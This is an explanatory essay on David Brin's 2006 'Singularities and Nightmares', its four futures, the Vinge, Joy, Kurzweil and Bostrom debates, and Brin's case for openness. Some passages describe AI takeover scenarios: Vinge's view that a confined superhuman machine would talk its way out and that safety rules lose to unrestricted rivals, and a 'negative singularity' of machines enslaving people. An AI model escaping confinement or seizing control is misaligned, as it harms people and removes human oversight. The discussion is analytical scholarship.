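# David Brin's "Singularities and Nightmares" (2006): four paths through a technological singularity

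## The singularity debate before the essay, 1993 to 2005

"Singularities and Nightmares", an essay by David Brin, appeared in the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* in March 2006. It sorts the futures that fast-advancing technology might bring humanity into four: self-destruction, a positive singularity, a negative singularity and a retreat into tradition. Brin has a doctorate in physics from the University of California, San Diego, and his science-fiction novels have won Hugo and Nebula awards, according to the biography on his website. He also wrote *The Transparent Society* (1998), a non-fiction book on secrecy and privacy.

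The essay joined a debate that was already more than a decade old. A technological singularity is a point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that earlier models of the future fail. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its usual form in a paper he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993.

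### Vinge's forecast

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Because enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had already been making such claims for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints the original text with his notes from 2003, in which he still thought the range reasonable.

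Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up" and surpass people, or large networks might do so together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user would count as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge's forecast mostly extrapolates from the steady growth in computing power over the preceding decades. He knew this basis was uncertain. He reports that at a 1992 workshop, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others suspected they fell short by up to ten orders of magnitude, in which case the singularity might never come.

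The mechanism is a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. Natural selection solves problems slowly, by trying solutions out in the world. Humans can simulate the trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster than humans would bring another jump of the same kind, including in the design of their successors. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

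Vinge argues that prediction fails beyond that point because the new regime would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals. Greater speed would be only part of the difference. He asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubts that even a thousand years of a dog's experience would produce any human insight. If some superhuman minds are as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, people will not be able to match them by thinking longer. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it marks a place at which the usual rules break down. Vinge did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

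Vinge was pessimistic about stopping the process. He argued that every advance in automation confers an economic or military advantage, so a government that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also didn't believe a superhuman machine could be kept locked up, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers would, over years of its own time, talk its way out. Built-in rules would fail too, because any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Vinge named human extinction as one possible result. In *Technological Singularity*, a version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) wrote that the best he could hope for was that humans would become their own successors.

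The strongest objection to the whole forecast, he wrote in the 2003 notes, was that engineers might build enough raw computing power and still fail to organise it. Under his half-joking law for this case, the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Hardware that doubles at regular intervals would then produce only small, equal steps in performance, with no runaway.

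### Brin's comment and Vinge's reply

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized a critical discussion of Vinge's idea of the singularity. According to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did, including Brin. Vinge then replied to them, and an open discussion followed by email from 6 to 20 September. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) later reprinted Brin's comment with several of the others.

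Brin begins with a sceptical history. Most people who dreamed of a higher human state, he writes, sought it through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. He uses the term "techno-transcendentalism" for a newer tradition of seeking it through knowledge and skill. He includes Marxists and Freudians, since both built models of society or the mind and promised greater happiness from applying them. He adds eugenics, the nuclear enthusiasts of the 1950s who promised energy too cheap to meter, the space-colony movement of the 1970s and 1980s, and the internet users of his day who expected encryption and anonymity to deliver total freedom. He says such dreams often come with contempt for contemporary society and a belief that salvation lies outside it. He sees the singularity as the latest of these dreams, a faith that growth in machines' power to calculate will bring equally profound growth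 in human knowledge and power.

But Brin then calls a singularity highly likely, because the alternative is "simply too awful to accept". That is only a reason to hope for one. His next argument is stronger. He says the means of mass destruction, from atom bombs to germ warfare, are "democratizing", spreading from nations to groups and then to individuals, and everyone is doomed unless sanity and wisdom spread quickly too. He also says strong evidence shows that education and good sense in Western civilisation are at their highest level ever, but he cites none. His argument therefore establishes what survival would require but leaves open whether people will manage it.

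Brin rules out one popular future, the high-tech squalor of *Blade Runner* and cyberpunk fiction, because he thinks a world with massive technology and no matching improvement in accountability could not sustain itself. That leaves three options, which Vinge quotes in his reply. Humanity may achieve a singularity, or at least "a phase shift, to a higher and more knowledgeable society", perhaps with unimaginable problems of its own. Humanity may instead destroy itself, or retreat into a more traditional society that discourages the kind of exploration that could lead to either of the other outcomes.

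Brin takes retreat seriously because he regards the modern West as an exception. In his view, individualism, belief in progress and above all suspicion of authority are rare in history, and most cultures repressed them because they threatened the stable order on which ruling classes depended. He does not assume that the exception will last. If people became so suspicious of authority that they mistrusted even their best institutions, they could pull the civilisation apart before it achieved anything like what Vinge describes. He sees science, justice, democracy and free markets as counterweights to this danger, and all of them depend on open flows of information, as he had just argued in *The Transparent Society*.

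Brin closes by asking what type of singularity would be desirable. If artificial beings are to replace organic humans, can people design them to think of themselves as human, "or will we simply become obsolete?" He does not much like the idea of all minds fusing into one near-divine being, which he associates with the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He prefers a version from his novel *Earth*, in which individuals persist while contributing to a planetary consciousness. He also mentions a novel in progress in which conservative robots hold off a human singularity for thousands of years because they fear it would harm people.

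Vinge took Brin's three options in turn. He thought self-destruction was quite plausible, because the peaceful 1990s might prove a short pause before weapons of mass destruction became very widely available. He added that intelligence as a "self-lethal adaptation" would explain the Fermi paradox, the lack of any sign of alien civilisations, better than the singularity does. Retreat, the third option, reminded him of the work of Gunther Stent, a biologist who had predicted an end of progress in 1969, and he expected such a world to have ups and downs, including fallen civilisations. Stent's future matches Brin's option only loosely. As Vinge describes it elsewhere in the replies, progress in Stent's future levels off because tools and design problems become too complex, whereas the people in Brin's option turn away from research on purpose.

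Vinge's answer on the singularity itself matters most for what Brin wrote later. Vinge identified Brin's first option with his own concept, which he said involves only two claims. The first is that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and the second is that the progress resulting from that intelligence will be harder to understand than past advances. Unfortunately, he wrote, this "does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". In the email discussion that followed, under the heading *Singularity: Vinge responds*, he repeated that his concept leaves the form of the post-human world entirely unspecified.

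Brin's list has no place for a transition that produces superhuman machines and ends badly for people. It would count as a singularity by its cause but as destruction by its result, and Brin had described his singularity as a step up to a higher society. His question about becoming obsolete shows that he had considered the possibility, but he raised it after the list and did not number it. A separate negative singularity, in which machines take over against human interests, would fill this gap. Its later appearance in the 2006 essay need not be traced to Vinge's reply, since the danger had long been familiar in the debate and in science fiction.

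Vinge's other critics mostly attacked the claim that the world after a singularity is unknowable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that if nothing could be known about it, nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well. Vinge kept his intuition but conceded that a milder view had become more plausible to him, and that in a slow transition, speculation about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death. This concession matters for anyone who, like Brin, wants people to avoid disasters by imagining them first.

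By 2005 Vinge was dividing singularities by speed. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon, but added that it could itself be catastrophic. A "soft takeoff" would last years and leave time for planning. A "hard takeoff" might be over in less than 100 hours, and its worst form would be the climax of an arms race. He still thought research bans were futile. He advised favouring technologies that amplify human intelligence, in public and for as many people as possible, so that researchers could keep up with events.

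### Joy and Kurzweil

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued for giving up some research altogether. He had met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and was alarmed by Kurzweil's forecast that people would merge with robots. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) described the danger he saw in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics.

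Joy set these technologies apart because their products can copy themselves. A single engineered organism or microscopic robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. They also don't need the rare materials or large facilities that had kept nuclear weapons in the hands of states. Knowledge alone would be enough, and Joy coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for this danger. Brin had worried in 1998 that weapons would reach ever smaller groups, and Joy described how that could happen. Joy added that companies seeking profit, not governments, were doing most of the work. He expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 by about 2030.

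Joy rejected two other responses before settling on relinquishment, which means limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He argued that escape into space would abandon most people and probably carry the same troubles along, and that defensive shields would come too late and could be as dangerous as the threat. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed one such shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, and Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself. Relinquishment is much narrower than Brin's retreat, since the rest of science would continue. Joy's precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, on the reasoning that rogue states and terrorists could easily copy them once they were developed.

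Joy knew that verification was the weak point of his plan. Inspectors of nuclear programmes could measure radioactivity and tell military from commercial work reasonably well. That distinction is harder to draw in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, so inspectors would have to examine ordinary companies on an unprecedented scale, intruding on privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would have to be willing to blow the whistle. The futurist Max More, in his reply *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, doubted that anyone could hold every company, government and hidden group to such a plan, and thought that coercive enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". Vinge's point about competition is another objection to Joy's plan. The biological weapons precedent is only a partial answer to it, because the United States gave up a weapon that it judged a liability,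 whereas Joy was asking companies to give up products they expected to sell.

Kurzweil agreed with Joy more than their public roles suggested. Event organisers often paired them as optimist and pessimist, but Kurzweil recalls that he usually ended up defending Joy against experts who thought the technologies were impossible. He disagreed with Joy about the remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

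Kurzweil made his full case in the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which sets the date at 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the arithmetic. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars should buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's purchases add at least 10²⁶, Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars should buy 10²⁶. The same annual spending would then add 10³⁵, a billion times the human total, which is the advantage Kurzweil claims for the machine intelligence created in 2045. The calculation counts computations and assumes that software able to use them will arrive on time, which Vinge's half-joking law puts in doubt.

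Kurzweil's optimism rests on two further claims. In *Reinventing humanity*, a magazine article that restates his position, Kurzweil (2006) expects people to merge with the new intelligence through microscopic robots in the brain, and argues that this intelligence should still count as human because human civilisation produced it. He also expects constructive uses of technology to keep outweighing destructive ones, provided that investment in defensive technology rises steeply. He would accept a narrow relinquishment, for instance of devices that can replicate in the wild without any human control, and he and Joy had jointly criticised the publication of the 1918 influenza genome. He considers anything broader ethically unjustified, given the disease and poverty that technology could relieve.

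Joy and Kurzweil thus expected the same technologies at roughly the same time, and disagreed chiefly over whether defences could keep pace with threats. Kurzweil's optimism is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same article that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard challenged him on this as soon as the book came out. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) noted that the book's survey of dangers covers genetic engineering and microscopic robots but leaves out AI, and that Kurzweil later reassures readers that AI will reflect our values "because it will be us". Hibbard asked "But which of us?" and answered that it would be the wealthy and powerful first, and the rest later if the wealthy and powerful allowed it.

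## The 2006 essay and its four paths

Brin's essay was part of a project on molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products with machines that place molecules precisely. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research and advocacy group, had recruited experts from several disciplines to draw up policies for using the technology safely. Kurzweil was among them, according to ScienceBlog's *Kurzweil, Others Form Task Force on Nano’s Societal Implications*.

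The task force wanted to establish which risks were real and how they related to one another before proposing remedies, according to a statement by the centre on Nanotechnology Now, a news site. It therefore began with independent essays, each on a specific concern. Eleven appeared in *Nanotechnology Perceptions* in March 2006 and on two websites, Wise-Nano and Kurzweil's own KurzweilAI. A second group was due about six weeks later.

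*New nanotechnology analysis* (2006) reproduces the centre's list of the eleven essays, with Brin's last. Most of the others deal with one aspect of the technology. Robert Freitas asked whether molecular manufacturing was too dangerous to allow, Tom Cowper wrote about policing, and Giulio Prisco wrote about an open-source economy. J. Storrs Hall, just before Brin in the list, asked whether AI was near a takeoff point. An essay on the singularity fit with these because nanotechnology was central to both Joy's fears and Kurzweil's hopes. Anyone who took either seriously had to ask where the technology would eventually lead, as well as how it would affect police work or trade.

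The essay has had three subtitles. The centre's list gives "The Range of Our Futures". Brin's web page *DAVID BRIN's speculations about the future* gives "Extremes of Optimism and Pessimism About the Human Future", as does the copy republished by the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival. A Lifeboat Foundation biography of Brin attaches this second subtitle to the 2006 journal, but the centre's list is better evidence for what the journal printed, since it dates from the month of publication and comes from the group behind the essays. Author Wars' catalogue entry *Singularities and Nightmares* records a third, "The Range of Our Possible Futures", in the 2017 anthology *Cities of Empowerment*. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2020 Guardian Award* (2020) calls its copy of the essay the foundation's "most Digged article ever", after Digg, a website where users voted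 for stories they liked.

### From a small laboratory to four futures

Brin opens with changes that might come within about twenty years. For example, biologists might make biochemical laboratories small enough to carry and cheap enough to own, as engineers had done with computers that once filled rooms. Private individuals could then do work that had needed a building and a trained staff.

The comparison with computers is better for predicting who will have access to a technology than how fast it will improve. Engineers made computers faster by making their parts smaller, but cells don't grow faster in a smaller dish. A small laboratory also needs chemicals, and governments and suppliers can control who gets them. Still, a technology can spread beyond the few institutions that once controlled it without improving as fast as computers did.

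Brin then names his four paths, which add a negative singularity to the three options of 1998. *Singularity visions* (2009), a blog post that introduced Brin as a guest writer, reports his view that humanity is probably on its way to a singularity, but that it is not inevitable and nobody can know its exact nature. This position is more moderate than that of Kurzweil, who had given a date. The shrinking laboratory could contribute to all four paths. The routes traced below from the laboratory to each outcome illustrate how that might happen and are not a paraphrase of Brin.

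**Self-destruction** is the end of civilisation by its own inventions. A cheap laboratory would be an obvious way for weapons to spread to individuals, as Brin had feared in 1998. Somebody could use one to make a dangerous microbe, deliberately or by accident. But an attacker also needs to know what to make and how to spread it, and a smaller laboratory helps mainly with production. The same equipment would help defenders too, if local clinics could use it to identify a new disease and make a treatment within days. Whether the danger grows therefore depends on whether attack or defence gains more from the cheaper tools, the question that had divided Joy and Kurzweil. Even a terrible epidemic might leave enough people and institutions to rebuild civilisation.

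Molecular manufacturing offers other routes to the same result. The most famous is "grey goo", in which microscopic machines multiply out of control and consume the living world. The centre's researchers thought this unlikely to threaten human survival, according to *From Heaven to Doomsday*, a February 2006 article by one of the centre's founders on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The article still treats free-living replicators as a matter for regulators, because somebody will probably build them one day. Mike Treder's contribution to the eleven essays, "Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel", was about the more familiar danger of weapons.

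**A positive singularity** leaves humans, or successors they would welcome, wiser and more capable. Elsewhere, under the heading "pursuing the good singularity" on his website, Brin asks whether people can make the next generation both more ethical and vastly more powerful in science and technology, and adds that "Only that combination can save the world." By this standard, greater intelligence alone would not make a singularity positive.

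The small laboratory could contribute at first through medicine, as doctors fitted drugs to individual patients. To reach a singularity in Vinge's sense, biologists would then have to improve the human intellect, the last of his four routes, and the improved researchers would have to design better improvements. This process would be slow, because a change made in embryos takes about twenty years to produce an adult scientist, and Brin looks only that far ahead. Improving the intellect would also supply only half of Brin's combination, since a drug that improved memory would work for honest and dishonest people alike.

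In **a negative singularity**, machines take over. *From Heaven to Doomsday* calls one version of this "Enslavement". If designers give intelligent machines no built-in conscience, a dominant machine or a network of them might conclude that enslaving people served its interests. The proposed safeguard is a more sophisticated form of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that keep robots obedient and harmless in his fiction. Vinge's point about competition from unrestricted machines counts against this safeguard, so the takeover could happen even if most designers were careful.

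Laboratories can't think, however large they are, so this path needs AI from another source. Software confined to a computer can act on the physical world only through people or equipment, and thousands of cheap, automated, networked laboratories would provide that equipment. Even without a hostile machine, researchers might gradually hand over decisions to software if it chose the experiments and ran them faster than any person could check.

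The definition also leaves out a danger described on Brin's own website. An entry on human augmentation calls the risk from artificially intelligent machines well known, and calls the risks from people and organisations that enhance themselves with sensors and computers "more immediately pressing". If a small group of enhanced people dominated everyone else, that would be a bad outcome of greater-than-human intelligence, even though no machine had taken over. Hibbard had raised this possibility in objecting to Kurzweil.

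**Retreat**, the return to a more traditional society, appears in *Singularity visions* as neo-Luddism, after the English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s. A home-made outbreak from the laboratory might start a retreat by scaring voters, who could demand licences for the equipment, then a ban, and then limits on the computing and chemistry that would let people rebuild it. The ban would be hard to enforce because inspectors can find a nuclear enrichment plant far more easily than a small machine in a spare bedroom. To be sure that nobody had one, a government would have to watch homes and workplaces closely, and it would need other governments to do the same. A retreat from this technology would therefore probably concentrate power.

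Brin plainly dislikes that prospect. On his website he calls oligarchy a "pyramid scheme" that failed the test of governance in nearly all previous civilisations, stifling creativity and leading societies to ruin. This is a very broad historical claim. If nearly all past civilisations were ruled this way, societies tend to return to oligarchy, and the danger of retreat is real. But some of those civilisations lasted for many centuries, so his evidence is better at showing that retreat would be oppressive than that it would quickly fail.

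### Overlaps and gaps in the list

The four paths overlap. If machines killed every human being, the outcome would be a negative singularity by its cause and self-destruction by its result. A reader can distinguish the two by asking whether any intelligence survives. Positive and negative singularities can be the same kind of event, judged differently. Suppose that artificial minds peacefully replaced humanity over several generations and preserved its art and science. Someone who regarded them as humanity's children could call that positive, while someone who cared about the survival of human beings would call it a disaster. Brin allows for successors that people would welcome, but leaves open which people must welcome them and whether a generation brought up by the machines would count.

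A negative singularity can also be a retreat. In the novel Brin was writing in 1998, the conservative robots are in charge and human society stands still, so it fits both categories. It also shows that machines could take over out of concern for people.

One path can also lead to another over time. A partial catastrophe could produce a retreat, as frightened survivors gave up the technology that had nearly killed them. A retreat could also come before a collapse, because a society that stopped research would keep the weapons it had already built but stop developing defences against them. Vinge's objection to bans applies here too, since one country could continue its research in secret. Retreat is therefore safe only if nearly everyone joins and nobody later changes their mind.

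The list is therefore better read as a set of conditions in which humanity might find itself than as four separate roads. Even so, it is incomplete, because all four paths begin with human technology, and a large asteroid could end civilisation whatever people invented. In his *Salon* article "How Will the World End?", Brin considers whether nature might bring humanity down as it did the dinosaurs. Leaving out such threats makes sense in an essay about technological choices, but it matters for judging retreat, because a society that gave up advanced research would also lose some of its ability to detect and deflect asteroids.

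A larger gap in the list is slow, ordinary progress. Medicine could improve a little each year and computers could become more useful, while people stayed in charge and nothing happened that deserved to be called a singularity. Brin's 1998 list had accepted a mere "phase shift" as a lesser form of singularity. If the positive path still includes such a shift, it covers gradual improvement but no longer requires the superhuman intelligence in Vinge's definition. Otherwise, the list omits the future that many people would expect by default, at least over twenty years. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows*, a later series of eight fictional scenarios, covers the near future, when societies have to live with a new technology before anyone knows how it will turn out.

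The list also treats humanity as a single group that would follow one path. Damien Broderick's essay in the same set discussed how cultures would differ in adopting molecular manufacturing. Such differences could leave one region in retreat while another advanced quickly, and relations between the two might decide the outcome for both.

### Bostrom's four families

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom also divides the long-term future into four families of scenarios, but he sorts them by the level of human capability over time. In the first, humanity becomes extinct. In the second, recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. In the third, a plateau, it levels off at or somewhat above its present condition. In the last, humanity reaches posthumanity, which he defines as having at least one of a list of features, such as a life expectancy of more than 500 years or a population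 of more than a trillion.

Bostrom's scheme fills two of the gaps in Brin's. It treats recurrent collapse as a separate category, and its plateau category can include both a society that chose to stop and one whose progress petered out. It also covers natural disasters, because Bostrom counts human extinction whatever the cause. But it lacks the distinction Brin added in 2006, which sorts outcomes partly by whether people would want them. A trillion people living under despotic machines could still meet Bostrom's test for posthumanity. Brin's criterion is vaguer than a count of years or people, but more relevant to someone choosing a policy.

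Bostrom notes that a species can disappear by dying out with no meaningful continuation or by turning into something else, so the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not by itself be a disaster. Much of the dispute over whether a given singularity is positive is about what would make a continuation meaningful, which Bostrom's distinction does not settle.

He also offers a reason to doubt that retreat could last. The chance that humanity will have gone extinct or reached posthumanity by a given date can only rise as the date gets later. Avoiding both forever would require something to keep civilisation within a fairly narrow band. To take an invented figure, if a stable society had a 1 per cent chance each century of leaving its plateau for good, its chance of still being there after 10,000 years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. After 50,000 years it would be below 1 per cent. But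 this assumes the risk is constant. A traditional society that became steadily better at suppressing change could lower the risk each century and last far longer, so the argument is weakest against the most repressive kind of retreat.

None of these schemes is a forecast in the way Kurzweil's date is. Bostrom accepts that predictions about technology and society have been notoriously unreliable, but he rejects Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz's claim, in a paper on nanotechnology, that predictability is "irrelevant" to preparing for the future. Deciding what to prepare for takes at least a rough idea of what could happen. Brin's list can provide that even if nobody can attach probabilities to its four paths.

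### Vinge's futures without a singularity

A year after Brin's essay, Vinge examined the possibility that his own forecast was wrong in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation. He supposed that engineers never learn to write the software that would make powerful hardware intelligent, and he described three ways history might then continue. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, reported that he still expected a singularity within the next few decades.

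"A Return to MADness" is the closest to Brin's path of self-destruction. The title refers to mutually assured destruction, the doctrine by which nuclear powers deter one another with the threat of annihilation. Vinge feared that its logic keeps raising the level of damage that planners consider acceptable, while very able people work to make still greater destruction possible. He could think of no other threat in which human genius was "so explicitly aimed at our own destruction". This danger comes from governments doing their planning well, whereas Joy and Brin worried about small groups and individuals. A policy against one danger may do little about the other, since controls on small laboratories, for example, would not reduce nuclear arsenals.

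In "The Wheel of Time", civilisations fall and rise again over very long periods, much as in Bostrom's recurrent collapse. Vinge regarded self-sufficient settlements away from Earth as the best insurance against such disasters. Joy's objection to escape into space is weaker against settlements meant as insurance, since they could preserve humanity without moving most people off Earth, but they would not prevent the disaster on Earth.

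The remaining scenario, "The Golden Age", describes slow progress and has no clear place in Brin's list. Vinge offered it to balance the pessimism of the first scenario, and he thought some trends already favoured it. He said that human attitudes can change within a generation, and that when people have hope, information and communication, they soon begin to act more wisely than their elites. The internet strengthens this tendency even if superhuman intelligence never arrives. Such a future would need no singularity, but it would depend heavily on ordinary people being able to learn what was going on and discuss it.

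## The case for openness and reciprocal accountability

Brin's remedy for the dangers of new technology is the open discussion that Vinge's Golden Age also requires. He argues that powerful technologies are spreading, so more people can do great harm by malice or mistake. Rivals are good at spotting the errors that people miss in themselves, but they can criticise only what they can find out about. Secrecy therefore raises the risk of disaster.

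The 2006 essay gives the first and last steps of this argument. It starts with the spread of technology and recommends using open criticism to anticipate failures and build resilient institutions. The claim that a free society depends on mutual accountability, which needs open information, comes from *The Transparent Society*. Brin's *George Orwell and the Self-Preventing Prophecy*, written for a 1999 conference and later revised, is the fullest source for the steps about self-deception and rivals.

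### Self-deception and rivals

In the Orwell essay, Brin traces most of history's ruinous decisions to rulers who deceived themselves and ignored the warnings of others. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's advice that "you must not fool yourself — and you are the easiest person to fool." He admires Orwell for showing that tyranny is stupid as well as cruel. The rulers of Oceania, the dictatorship in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, stay in power by suppressing criticism, so they never learn that they are impoverishing their own country. In a talk in the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *CReST Bold Ideas Seminar* (2013), Brin adds an explanation from Robert Wright's book *The Moral Animal*. Evolution made humans excellent liars, and Brin thinks they are especially good at lying to themselves.

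This is too simple as history, since democracies with a free press have also blundered into disastrous wars. But Brin also distrusts unwatched leaders because their interests only partly overlap with everyone else's. A well-informed ruler may still choose badly for the country. Information may be enough to correct an honest mistake, but a selfish decision calls for a penalty. Brin therefore wants reciprocal accountability, in which rival parties, including the powerful, can see, criticise and penalise one another's errors.

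Brin thinks science, justice, democracy and markets already work this way. A scientist can build a reputation by refuting a rival's result, and a defence lawyer can win a case by exposing weak evidence. Opposition parties gain votes from a government's failures, and firms gain customers from a competitor's bad product. None of them has to be wise or unselfish. Brin thinks hardly anyone has the maturity to police their own conduct, but an open society makes up for this because opponents "eagerly pounce on each others' errors".

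All four institutions also depend on some secrecy. Voters cast secret ballots, lawyers keep their clients' confidences, scientists review papers anonymously and firms guard trade secrets. In several of these cases, secrecy protects critics who might otherwise keep quiet for fear of revenge. The four institutions therefore support openness as a default, with each exception justified individually. Brin takes a position close to this in an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He says that soldiers, police and other protectors need tactical secrecy, but that they must justify it and it must eventually expire.

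Openness in Brin's sense also differs from surveillance because it lets people watch the powerful in return. In Orwell's novel, the rulers watch everybody through the telescreen and send back only propaganda, while nobody can watch the rulers. Brin expects cameras to become so small and cheap that no law will stop the powerful from using them, so a ban would only take them away from everyone else. He therefore wants to "ensure that the lenses point both ways". He imagines glasses that recognise every passer-by and display a short biography, while the passers-by read the same about the wearer. He admits that this may sound horrific, but asks how anyone would prevent it.

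### Anticipation and resiliency

Anticipation means finding possible failures early enough to avoid them. Brin's favourite example is the self-preventing prophecy, a warning so effective that people act to stop what it describes. He suggests that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was one, because it made millions of readers determined to resist anything like Big Brother. He says much the same of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides, and of films about accidental nuclear war such as *Dr. Strangelove*. Such works criticise mistakes before anyone makes them, and Brin (2016), in *Sci Fi Warnings and Optimism*, connects them with his larger argument by saying that eager complainers are the best people to reveal the dangers ahead.

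The idea is hard to test because, when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it is difficult to tell whether the warning worked or the danger was never serious. Brin concedes that nobody can ever prove these works made a difference, though he thinks they undeniably made many people pay attention. There is better evidence for some works than for others. The United States banned most uses of the pesticide DDT ten years after Carson's book, so historians can look for evidence that her readers influenced the regulators. It is much harder to name a decision that Orwell's novel changed.

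A warning can be effective without being accurate. Brin says on the page *frequently asked questions about DAVID BRIN* that prediction nearly always fails when it serves as polemic, yet most of his examples are polemics. A frightening enough story about home laboratories might prevent new medicines along with new diseases, so warnings need criticism as much as plans do.

Resiliency is the capacity to absorb and recover from problems that nobody foresaw. Brin told Communications of the ACM that professional protectors specialise in anticipation, which makes it hard for them to appreciate how people cope when plans fail. His example is United Flight 93 on 11 September 2001. After every precaution had failed, the passengers organised themselves and stopped the hijackers from using the plane as a weapon. They were able to act because they had learned by telephone what had happened to the other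 planes, so resiliency also depended on information. The country benefited from their resilience, but everyone aboard died.

Brin's practical proposals are modest. When a mobile network fails, phones could pass text messages to one another until one reached a working tower. He says that Qualcomm has already built this feature into its chips but that phone companies refuse to turn it on. Most American solar roofs shut down during a blackout so that stray current can't injure repair workers. Brin would replace the cut-off with a $200 switch that still protects the workers but powers two or three household sockets. These measures would help after a storm, a cyberattack or a solar flare, without anyone having to predict which was coming. They would help much less against an engineered disease, and perhaps not at all against hostile machines.

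Crow and Sarewitz, whose dismissal of prediction Bostrom rejected, would rely mainly on this kind of preparation, backed by "a foundation of knowledge upon which to base action". Brin wants anticipation as well. The summary of his 2013 talk lists anticipation as already happening and resilience as still missing. He also has a reason to expect surprises. In *The Odd Way We Design Our Destiny*, he writes that if the forecasts of superhuman intelligence are right, the change will happen faster than a new generation can be taught to cope, and people will have to improvise.

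### What criticism needs in order to work

An example with invented figures, which are not Brin's, shows how much his remedy depends on who the critics are. Suppose that a new technology has a serious flaw and that 20 critics examine it, each with a 10 per cent chance of spotting the flaw. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 88 per cent.

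Now suppose that all 20 critics share a blind spot, perhaps because they had the same training, so that either all of them see the flaw or none does. They then have a 90 per cent chance of missing it, the same as a single critic. If they instead form four independent groups of five like-minded people, they count as four critics, and the chance of missing the flaw is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Adding more people to the same four groups would not reduce it.

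Critics also need access to the technology. If secrecy lets only five of the 20 independent critics examine it, the chance that all five miss the flaw is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. This is the simplest argument for openness, and it holds even if the insiders are honest.

Critics who find a flaw also need some power to get it corrected, whether through a court, a regulator, an election or customers who can go elsewhere. If the owners of the technology acted on only half of the flaws that critics found, the chance of correction would fall from 88 to 44 per cent. There must also be time to correct the flaw before it does damage. An accurate report that arrives after an epidemic has started is too late to prevent it, though it may help to prevent the next one.

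Even under good conditions, 20 critics would miss about six of every 50 such flaws. Bringing the chance of missing a given flaw below 1 per cent would take 44 independent critics, so resiliency is still needed to handle the flaws that critics miss.

Brin's argument tends to leave out false alarms. If each of the 20 critics has a 5 per cent chance of condemning a sound design, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Somebody then has to decide which complaints are right. Scientists can run experiments and courts can reach verdicts, but arguments on the internet often have no way of ending. Brin has proposed "disputation arenas" for this purpose, meant to turn conflict and competitiveness to society's benefit. His remedy needs something like them, because people who cannot tell good warnings from bad may ignore them all.

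### Bans, dangerous knowledge and final mistakes

Joy's relinquishment would reduce the need for criticism by giving up the most dangerous research. Brin told his 2013 audience that slowing down was not an option, but he accepts that a pause has worked at least once. In Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, he points to the 1975 Asilomar moratorium, when biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments and agreed on safety procedures. He says the result lasted almost half a century. In his view, it worked because the important players were few and mature, and were known and transparent to one another.

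Cheap laboratories in private homes would meet none of those conditions, so the example supports Brin's doubts about a general ban. It also suggests that openness and relinquishment conflict less than they seem to, because a more transparent world would make Joy's plan easier to verify, and so make narrow bans easier to agree on and enforce. Brin's argument therefore counts against relinquishment as a substitute for openness, but it does not rule out bans in an open society.

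Publication creates a different problem, because some knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. With the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, a small group might be able to make the virus in a year, while a vaccine took several years to develop and distribute. Sharing the sequence more widely would then increase the danger, even if most readers were honest.

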